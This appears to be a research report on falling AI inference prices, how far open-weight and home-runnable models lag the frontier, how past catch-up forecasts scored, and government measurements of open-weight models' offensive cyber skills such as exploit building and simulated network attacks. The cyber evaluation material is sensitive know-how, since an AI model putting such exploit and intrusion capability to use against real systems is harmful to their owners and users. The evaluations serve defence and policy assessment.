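Prices fall much more slowly for customers who keep using the same model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. In 2025 and 2026, prices fell by about 10% a year for an unchanged model and by about 50% a year after adjusting for quality. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. The quality-adjusted rate depends heavily on which benchmarks are included, and it changed by two-thirds when Zhu removed those whose questions may have leaked into training data.

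*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compared models within the same market tier and found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

| Source | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early 2025 | Benchmark score (price per token) | 9- to 900-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Capability level (price per task) | about 30-fold |
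| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score (price per question) | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score (price of the whole test) | 5- to 12-fold |
| Zhu | Quality of the models on sale (price per token) | 2.1-fold |
| Du | Market tier (price per token) | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | The model itself (price per token) | 1.1-fold |

Data from Gundlach and colleagues help explain the spread. At a constant score on GPQA Diamond, the price of open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year for the best-value models, but only 1.2-fold across all of them. The large figures therefore apply to buyers who always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough.

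### Why the price falls

Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall into three factors that multiply to give the total: cheaper chips, other technical improvements, and shrinking profit margins. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They therefore attributed the fall in open-weight prices to the two technical factors, and separated out the contribution of chips, whose price for a given performance drops by about 30% a year. They attributed the additional fall among closed models to shrinking margins.

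| Factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style problems |
|---|---|---|
| Better models and software | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper computing | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition on margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The technical factors are almost identical on the two tests, so by this account margins explain why prices fell faster for mathematics. But the margin factor is whatever remains after the other two are accounted for, so if the developers of closed models had improved their efficiency faster, the method would count that as competition.

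Smaller models probably account for much of the first factor. A developer can train a small model on far more text than would be economical if training were the only expense, then save money on every answer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models had about 20 times as much training data per parameter as a well-known 2022 rule recommends. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training can cut the compute needed for each answer to a tenth. This tradeoff favors companies with plenty of training compute, which may be one reason a leader such as OpenAI can also sell very cheap models.

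Software and design changes make each token cheaper. A model has to look back over the earlier text to write each token. GLM-5.2 picks out the relevant parts of that text once every four layers of its network instead of in every layer. Z.ai says this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 when the text is a million tokens long. A small draft model also proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to accept or reject. GLM-5.2 accepts 5.5 tokens per round, 20% more than its predecessor.

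Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. Epoch AI warns that such falls may slow, since there is probably a size below which models cannot be good general agents. It adds that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

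Chips may contribute more than the table suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

In August 2026, *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026) described token prices crashing as companies competed. Some of the low prices may not last. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's post, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss, so they have subsidized part of the fall in prices.

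### Models that fit on a gaming card

Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate combined four measures. Models that fit on one consumer graphics card were behind the frontier by 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 months in LMArena's votes on chatbot answers. The lag was longest where people judged the answers, which fits Epoch AI's warning that developers tune small models to benchmarks.

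Memory limits the size of these models. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes, of which Epoch AI set aside about 7 for the results a model stores while processing 8,000 tokens of text and 2 for other software. The remaining 23 gigabytes hold about 40 billion parameters at roughly half a byte each. When long reasoning extends the text to 20,000 tokens, the stored results take up about 16 gigabytes, and the largest model that fits has about 25 billion parameters.

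Epoch AI had not published a newer measurement by late November 2026, so there is only scattered evidence on whether the lag is still under a year. The olympiad model SU-01 and the image generator Qwen-Image-2.1 can both run at home, and each was about ten months behind the frontier. The investor Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o on HumanEval, 23 months after GPT-4o appeared. HumanEval consists of short coding problems, so this is weak evidence about longer work.

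Agent work may take much longer to reach home computers. In a talk summarized by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one 32-gigabyte card in about 18 months, in late 2027. GLM-5.2 was about two months behind the closed frontier on SWE-bench Pro, so the total lag would be about 20 months. Osman called the forecast conservative, so the wait could be shorter. A lag of under a year is plausible for short questions and contest problems, but nobody has shown it for long agent jobs.

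Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average only four months behind the frontier in early 2026, counting models of any size. The lag is longer for models that run on home computers because the open-weight models closest to the frontier are so large. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which at half a byte each would fill the memory of about 13 gaming graphics cards. Home users have to wait until someone trains a model about one-nineteenth that size to do the same work.

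### What kept costs high in 2026

Although a given level of skill gets cheaper over time, the best available model keeps getting more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Companies that ran short of capacity had to rent it on expensive short-term contracts, and then either raise prices or accept lower margins. Memory chips were also scarce, which is a particular problem for home users because memory determines which models they can run.

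Very large open-weight models are expensive to host, even though they are free to download. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) prices a top gaming card at about $2,000 and an H100 at more than $25,000. At the H100's price, the minimum of 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost at least $1.6 million. A hosting company can spread that cost over thousands of customers, but a single user would have to pay all of it.

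Long agent runs can cancel out much of the saving from cheaper tokens. Bogaart and colleagues report that the open-weight GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 per success on one set of long security tasks. People are also using agents far more. Epoch AI found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

### Occasional, continuous and private use

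A low price per task is enough for occasional users, whether or not the weights are public. Someone with ten hard problems a month can afford the best model on sale, since even at $2 per solved problem the monthly total is only $20.

Small differences in price add up for customers who run a model continuously at scale. A company that needs 10,000 successes a day would save about $2,300 a day by choosing Model B over Model A in the first table. Open weights help such customers because many companies can host the same model and compete for their business. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize* describes an index in which open models were 81% cheaper than closed ones on equivalent platforms. One hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis.

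Private use requires a model that fits on the user's own machine, which usually means the longest wait. Running a model this way rarely saves money. Suppose a $2,000 graphics card generates 100 tokens a second, day and night, and a hosting company would charge 50 cents per million for the same tokens. The card's daily output is worth about $4.30, and the electricity might cost $1.80. The card would pay for itself after about 26 months of nonstop use, or after 26 years at two hours a day. The advantages are that the data never leave the machine and no company can cut off access.

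## How past forecasts of catching up fared

Predictions of when followers would match the leading AI models go back at least to 2019, but few named a date. People who expected open-weight models to overtake the frontier have so far been wrong on the broad indexes. Assuming that each new model would keep its lead for as long as the last one did would have given a date far too early for GPT-3 and too late for GPT-4 and o1. Where open-weight models did catch up, how far off the forecasts were depends heavily on the benchmark.

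### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast of catching up requires knowing the level to match, the kind of model that has to match it, the measure used, and the predicted date. The error is the number of months by which the predicted date was too early or too late. If that date has passed and no model of that kind has reached the level, the error is at least the number of months since then.

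Many of the best-known statements about catching up have no deadline. But some report how long followers took last time, and assuming the same lag again gives a date. Scoring that date tests the lag as a rule of thumb rather than a forecast someone made.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, on 14 February 2019. It released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, because it feared people would use the full one for fake news and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work. OpenAI expected the limited release to reduce how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks. It promised to revisit the subject in six months but did not predict when a copy would appear. A post on the fast.ai site the next day, *Some thoughts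 on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), argued that the hardest step in technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved, which OpenAI had just done.

Both expectations held up. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish one but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By the end of the month, MIT Technology Review had reported on an open version by Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, and some researchers thought such copies had made OpenAI's caution pointless. The lag was therefore about six months for a public copy and less for a private one. OpenAI released the full model in November.

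Copies of GPT-2 appeared before there was much sign of the misuse OpenAI had feared. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported some online discussion of misusing GPT-2 but little sign that anyone was acting on it. They concluded that less skilled groups were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought, though they could not rule out secret work by governments or organized criminals.

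GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, took much longer to copy. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, December 2022), Ben Cottier studied how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but kept it private and published the paper a year later. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3, came out after 23 months. It was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks, and researchers had to apply for the weights. In November 2022, 30 months after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could yet freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

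Cottier considered computing power the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. He estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 but only $1.7 million for OPT-175B, partly because Meta had newer chips. DeepMind and Google already had the computing power and the engineers, but he thought they hadn't realized how useful models like GPT-3 would be until OpenAI published its work.

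Cottier was also 70% confident that the top three developers (OpenAI, Google and DeepMind) would publish less, and 65% confident that Google would release fewer of its best language models. Both predictions look right. A few months later, OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, and Google has kept its flagship Gemini models closed.

His predictions about the lag did less well. Cottier gave a 70% chance that, for the next five years, at least one developer willing to release its models could match the best language models within a year. Such developers missed that limit almost immediately with GPT-4, by about four months if the test is the release of a matching model, but open-weight developers have since stayed within a year on most measures. He also expected the front-runners to keep a lead of more than two years over other developers, but he did not specify which ones,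 so nobody can score that prediction.

### GPT-4 and the claims of 2023

Among recent models, GPT-4 took rivals the longest to match. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and it led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Both figures count all rivals, including closed models. *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, October 2024) reported that OpenAI's advantage had mostly disappeared over the previous year.

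Open-weight models took longer to catch up. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 16 months to match the original GPT-4, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* also puts the lag on WeirdML at more than a year. The lag was more than 18 months on METR's tests but just over five months on HumanEval's short coding problems.

Anyone who had applied GPT-3's 23-month lag to GPT-4's release would have expected a match in February 2025. It came in July 2024, seven months earlier, after a lag of 16 months. Developers trying to catch up with OpenAI had an unusually steady target in that period. SemiAnalysis points out that OpenAI built GPT-4's successors, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Counted from the end of training, GPT-4's lag was more than 23 months, about as long as GPT-3's lag counted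 from publication.

People who followed the new open models in 2023 made the opposite mistake. In April of that year Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, wrote an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, though they disagreed with it, and Fortune (2023) later identified Sernau as the writer. He wrote that the gap in quality was closing "astonishingly quickly", that the best small open models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", and that open alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changed course.

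Sernau's evidence was the rapid work on Meta's LLaMA after its weights leaked in early March. Within weeks, developers had run the model on a laptop and adapted it for a few hundred dollars. In one comparison, people preferred the open model's answers 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.7%. Sernau also compared this with image generation, where open access to Stable Diffusion had led to products and communities that DALL-E never acquired.

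Sernau's claim about ChatGPT was nearly right by that vote, but about 15 months too early by SemiAnalysis's broader combined score. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released that summer, scored 39.9 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, and no open-weight model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B a year later. The likely reason, as Gudibande and colleagues found, is that such models copied ChatGPT's style better than its knowledge. Sernau was right that adapting a model had become cheap, but he overestimated how much adaptation could add to a weak base model.

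Six months after the memo, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, declared that open-source models would "soon become unbeatable". In a market on the prediction site Manifold, *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?*, traders bet on whether it would be decisively clear to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky by the end of 2025 that open models were more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones. Open models could pass by filling the leaderboards, with closed models far behind, or by attracting most business spending on running AI. After the release of Llama 3.1 405B, one trader wrote that the gap had closed with a year and a half to spare, but in September 2024 the market's probability was only 12%. Closed models still led at the deadline, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic makes it very unlikely that most of the spending went to open models.

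In a July 2024 open letter quoted by Time, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected future Llama models "to become the most advanced in the industry". Llama 4, released in April 2025, fell well short of that, and no later Llama model has taken the lead.

### A lag of about a year

In November 2024, Epoch AI reported in another study led by Cottier that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Time magazine wrote that the gap could shrink further if Meta released Llama 4 openly.

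The gap shrank within three months, before Llama 4 was released, because of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that the article did not mention. A one-year lag would have meant waiting until September 2025 for an open model to match o1-preview. DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same thresholds in January 2025, almost eight months sooner. The one-year lag was also too long for GPT-4o, which DeepSeek V3 matched after about seven months on SemiAnalysis's tests.

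The one-year estimate was more accurate on harder tests. On SemiAnalysis's set for reasoning models, R1 did not match o1-preview, but an updated version did in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. The date derived from the estimate was therefore three and a half months too late. On WeirdML, no open-weight model had matched o1-preview after eleven months, so the one-year forecast was about right or too early.

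Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of the lag was three months, a quarter of the 2024 estimate. Much of the difference must come from the method, because the 2025 figure is an average that goes back to January 2023 and so includes most of the long wait for a model to match GPT-4. The 2024 study compared models on individual benchmarks and by training compute, while the 2025 study used a combined index.

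### The forecasts of 2026

In mid-2026, Dborin plotted the backward-looking lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. A line through its decline since summer 2024 reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin offered the date partly as a joke and warned that the average lag across 18 measures had stayed flat at just under five months.

On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 3.1 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The straight line had predicted no gap, and the flat average had overestimated it by almost two months. The most recent measurement was the best guide, since yaroslavvb had put the lag at 3.4 months in June, only 0.3 months too high. That closeness is partly luck, because the two figures come from different indexes and the lag had been only 2.1 months a month before the December reading. The straight line is also flawed whichever index is used, because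 extending it into 2027 puts open-weight models ahead of closed ones by a margin that grows every month.

On one measure the crossing came early: Kimi K3 had passed Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's agent tests by August.

Citizen Hacker's countdown to parity with Claude Mythos Preview requires scores of 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro and 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of cyber skills. The site fits a curve to the best scores so far on each benchmark and counts down to the last of the three predicted dates. New scores change the curve, so anyone checking the forecast's accuracy has to save a dated copy of it first. The site is also inconsistent about which models can end the countdown. In one place it accepts any model without access restrictions, which would include closed models on general sale, but in another it requires open weights. These two definitions could give dates many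 months apart.

The site's figures from April 2026 imply that open-weight models would catch up at different times in different skills. It put their latest lag in coding at 106 days, which implied they would match Mythos Preview by 22 July. That date was probably too early, because GLM-5.2 had reached 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro in June, still almost 16 points behind Mythos Preview. On GPQA Diamond, the site reported that open-weight models were 6.1 points behind and gaining about two points a quarter. At that rate they would catch up around January 2027, although the site expected that reasoning would not be the bottleneck.

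Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2026 that China would replicate Mythos within 12 months, by April 2027, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a weak source because it is AI-generated. As reported, the forecast includes no benchmark, and either an open or a closed Chinese model would satisfy it. GLM-5.3 had mixed results against a later Mythos model, so the forecast could come true early or fail depending on the test.

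Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend in cyber scores since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Someone extending that trend at the start of the year would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November. A forecast of when other models will reach a skill can therefore be wrong because the frontier model reaches it sooner than expected.

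### The scores

The table gives the error on the measure named in each row. Derived dates apply a reported lag to a later model.

| Forecast | Level to match, and follower | Predicted date | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | GPT-2, by other researchers | none | Public copy in August 2019 | Right, but undated |
| Rethink Priorities, December 2022 (derived) | GPT-4, by an open-weight model | February 2025 | July 2024, in Epoch AI's 2024 study | 7 months too late |
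| Sernau, April 2023 | ChatGPT, by open models | already matched | July 2024, on SemiAnalysis's tests | 15 months too early |
| Sernau, April 2023 | OpenAI, by open models | "eventually" | Not by December 2026 | No score possible |
| LeCun, October 2023 | All closed models, by open ones | End of 2025 (the market's deadline) | Not by December 2026 | At least 11 months too early |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | All rivals, by Llama | "future" models | Not by December 2026 | Wrong so far |
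| Epoch AI, November 2024 (derived) | o1-preview, by an open-weight model | September 2025 | January 2025, on several public benchmarks | 8 months too late |
| Dborin, mid-2026 | Best closed model, by an open-weight one | 3 December 2026 | 3.1 months behind that day | Too early |
| Citizen Hacker, April 2026 (derived) | Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Pro, by an open-weight model | 22 July 2026 | 62.1% in June, against 77.8% | Probably too early |
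| Amodei, April 2026 | Mythos, by Chinese developers | April 2027 | Not yet due | None yet |

Prediction sites add little to this record. On Metaculus, 77 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a yes to *Will OpenAI open-source GPT-3 before 2024?*, and OpenAI did not release the model. The question was about OpenAI's willingness to publish, so other developers could have matched GPT-3 without changing the answer.

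### Which way the errors ran

Every forecast that open models would take the lead was too early or remains unfulfilled. Open models had to pass a frontier that kept moving. Reaching a fixed level is easier, and the derived dates for matching GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview were too late on most tests. But Sernau was much too early in declaring that open models had reached ChatGPT's April 2023 level, which was also fixed.

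Assuming that the next lag will equal the last one would have been an unreliable way to forecast. The lag was six months for GPT-2, 23 for GPT-3, 16 for GPT-4 and 4.3 for o1-preview, which R1 matched. The forecast would therefore have been 17 months too short for GPT-3, seven too long for GPT-4 and almost 12 too long for o1-preview. It would have been within a month for Claude Opus 4.5, for which SemiAnalysis measured a lag of 4.8 months. These lags come from different measures, but the largest errors are too big for that to explain. Those errors came when the cost of training rose sharply, with GPT-3, and when a new kind of training proved easy to copy, with o1.

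Linear extrapolation has not clearly outperformed judgment. In the one direct comparison, Dborin's doubts were sounder than Dborin's linear extrapolation, and the trend in cyber scores missed Mythos Preview by seven months. Another extrapolation can't be judged yet. SemiAnalysis found that the time open models need to catch up with the first closed model of an era has halved with each era, most recently from 8.5 months to 4.8. One more halving would bring it to about 2.4 months. But the series has only three points, and because it starts with ChatGPT, it leaves out the period between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when the lag almost quadrupled.

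The choice of benchmark changed the measured lag by months in every case with more than one usable measure. GPT-4's lag ranges from five months to more than 18, and o1-preview's from four to more than 11. When a forecast names no benchmark, the forecaster and critics can each usually find one afterwards that supports their view of it.

These forecasts are also a biased sample. People remember Sernau's memo and LeCun's sentence because they were bold, and bold forecasts about open models are usually that they will catch up with or overtake closed ones. A 2023 forecast that open models would stay about a year behind would have been more accurate, but few people would have repeated it. The sample therefore probably exaggerates how often forecasters expected followers to catch up sooner than they did. Several of the forecasts also concern the same few models, so they are not independent tests.

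Prediction sites avoid part of this problem because they record the question and the odds before anyone knows the answer. But one of the two questions here was about OpenAI's publication policy and the other required a decisive victory for open models, so neither covered how many months a particular model's lead would last.

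## Measured delays in cyber capability

On most cyber tests in 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. The lag was shortest on brief, well-defined tasks and longest on attacks with many steps. The lag also depended heavily on the benchmark. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched Claude Mythos 5 within ten weeks on a test of reproducing known software flaws, but scored far below Mythos 5 on tests of turning flaws into working attacks.

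### What cyber tests measure

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let an outsider misuse a program, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. An attacker has to find a vulnerability and then build an exploit, and Epoch AI warns against confusing the two skills. A complete attack may also involve many steps across a network, which requires planning and recovering from mistakes.

In CyberGym, a model gets descriptions of 1,507 past vulnerabilities and has to crash the affected programs. These flaws have already been found, although news reports often describe CyberGym as a test of finding them. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for up to 16 increasingly serious capabilities, ending with arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and gives credit only for arbitrary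 code execution. According to Epoch AI, by June 2026 the best models had nearly maxed out every benchmark it knew of for finding new flaws in source code.

### GLM-5.2 in government tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 suit a person with some technical background, and the hardest eight require ten or more years of experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

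GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the strongest closed models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

GLM-5.2's four-month lag held at every level of difficulty. The closed models closest to GLM-5.2 were also the same when AISI used 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each. But the main comparison had only eight tasks at the top level, so the evidence about expert work is limited.

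AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier.

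These results resemble those in coding, where open-weight models also came closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such a model lacks the cyber skill for the next step or cannot sustain a long job. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the lag against a well-defended target could differ.

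AISI doesn't sell models, but it does have an interest in promoting a message, since it used the results to support official advice to strengthen cyber defenses. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models' capabilities because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

### What the tests cost

AISI compared each open-weight model with an older closed model at the developers' advertised prices.

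| | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a simulated network | $46 | $85 | $1.19 | $85 |
| One short task that both models always solved | $6.12 | $15.17 | $0.28 | $12.50 |

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 cost 40% as much as Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost about 2% as much as Opus 4.5. The second row covers only tasks that both models in the pair solved on every attempt, so these figures understate the relative cost of the cheaper models if those models fail more often on harder tasks.

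On the network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for little more than half the price. A run with Opus 4.5 cost about 71 times as much as V4-Pro's run, but made more progress. A user could afford many more runs with V4-Pro, although repetition helps little if the model always gets stuck at the same step. The open-weight prices are estimates of what Z.ai and DeepSeek would have charged, because AISI used other hosting companies. Running the weights on one's own machines would cost a different amount.

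### Cyber skill against general skill

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the federal standards agency, tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time. It ran the weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the model was working properly. It then combined several benchmarks into one score. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it 91% of the time.

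CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable in cyber as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The lag was about four months in cyber and six months overall.

The choice of tests may explain part of that difference. The cyber benchmarks that CAISI describes are public, while its software tests include a private one, on which GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6. Open-weight models usually look better on public tests. But AISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on its own short tasks, which weakens this explanation.

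CAISI's scores show how far the frontier had moved since February. CTF-Archive is a set of practice challenges in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 lagged by only four months, but it scored less than half as high on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview, which was released just over two months before it. The strongest closed models also rank differently on the two tests. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but slightly behind it on the challenges.

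CAISI is part of the US government, which accuses Z.ai of copying American models and wants American companies to stay ahead. This could bias the result in either direction, because a long lag would suggest that US policy is working and a short one would strengthen the case for tighter controls. CAISI also tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards off, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

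### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot released the model's weights. They described the assessment as preliminary because Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests they could run (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models.

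K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best publicly released closed models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the test shows that K3 can complete the attack, but only roughly how often.

CAISI's scores imply a lag of at least 3.6 months in exploit building at K3's level, though the institutes did not convert their results into months. Mythos Preview scored well above K3 and came out 111 days before K3's weights. The lag would be longer if an earlier closed model had also passed K3's score of 32%. Small differences on ExploitBench mean little, because GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the joint test than in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier.

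K3 was much closer to the frontier in coding, so skill at writing ordinary software evidently did not bring equal skill at building exploits.

### Time horizons in cyber

Lyptus Research applied METR's time horizon measure to offensive cyber tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, puts the horizon at a little over three hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6. Z.ai's GLM-5, the predecessor of the models discussed earlier in this report, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

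By coincidence, the horizon at the frontier has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If that trend is steady, a lag of 5.7 months means GLM-5 could handle tasks of roughly an hour and a half, about half as long as the best closed models could.

The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can matter more than its age. When Lyptus reran GPT-5.3-Codex's failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress, more than the entire lag. Testers usually give every model the same number of tokens. If they spent the same amount of money on each model instead, cheap models would get more tokens and the measured lag might be shorter.

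### The Cyber ECI

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI combines about fifteen benchmarks in the same way as its general index. Most of them test exploit building, and only one focuses on defense. Epoch AI took many scores from developers' reports and read others off published charts, rather than running most of the tests itself. The benchmarks include AISI's tasks and simulated networks, so the index is not fully independent of AISI's findings.

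Epoch AI also corrected for faulty tests. It treats 95% as a perfect score on CyberGym, because about one description in twenty is too vague to identify the flaw. It treats 65% as perfect on ExploitGym, because the benchmark's developers think only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow arbitrary code execution.

On 16 October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than Epoch AI's four-month average for general capability in early 2026, but close to the six months Epoch gets with its stricter matching rule.

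The result is harder to reconcile with the government tests. A delay of six to seven months means that GLM-5.3, at its release, matched models from January or February 2026, around the time of Opus 4.6. But AISI and CAISI had already put the weaker GLM-5.2 at that level in July. The index's emphasis on exploit building probably explains much of the disagreement. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's score was 81% of Opus 4.8's on the practice challenges but only 56% of it on ExploitBench.

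Epoch AI does not sell models, but OpenAI, which does, paid it to develop FrontierMath. Here, Epoch AI depends on developers more for data than for funding, because they decide which cyber scores to publish.

### The jump to Mythos Preview

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the lead came from its scores on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and an Anthropic test on programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain.

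Some published scores for Mythos Preview come from an earlier internal version that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's selected partners received a much stronger version in April. A later model that matches the earlier version's scores has therefore not matched the model Anthropic released.

Mythos Preview's lead in finding vulnerabilities is less certain. Twenty-one notable organizations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than in the average month of 2025, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may be due as much to spending as to skill. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools.

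The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but the report suggests that part of the skill of finding vulnerabilities was widely available before April. If so, Mythos Preview's announcement is a poor starting date for measuring how long cheap models take to acquire that skill.

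By June, security researchers considered GLM-5.2 as good as Mythos at finding bugs in some scenarios, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The security company Semgrep said GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 in some tests. Neither result extends to building exploits, where CAISI measured a large gap a few weeks later.

### GLM-5.3 against Mythos 5

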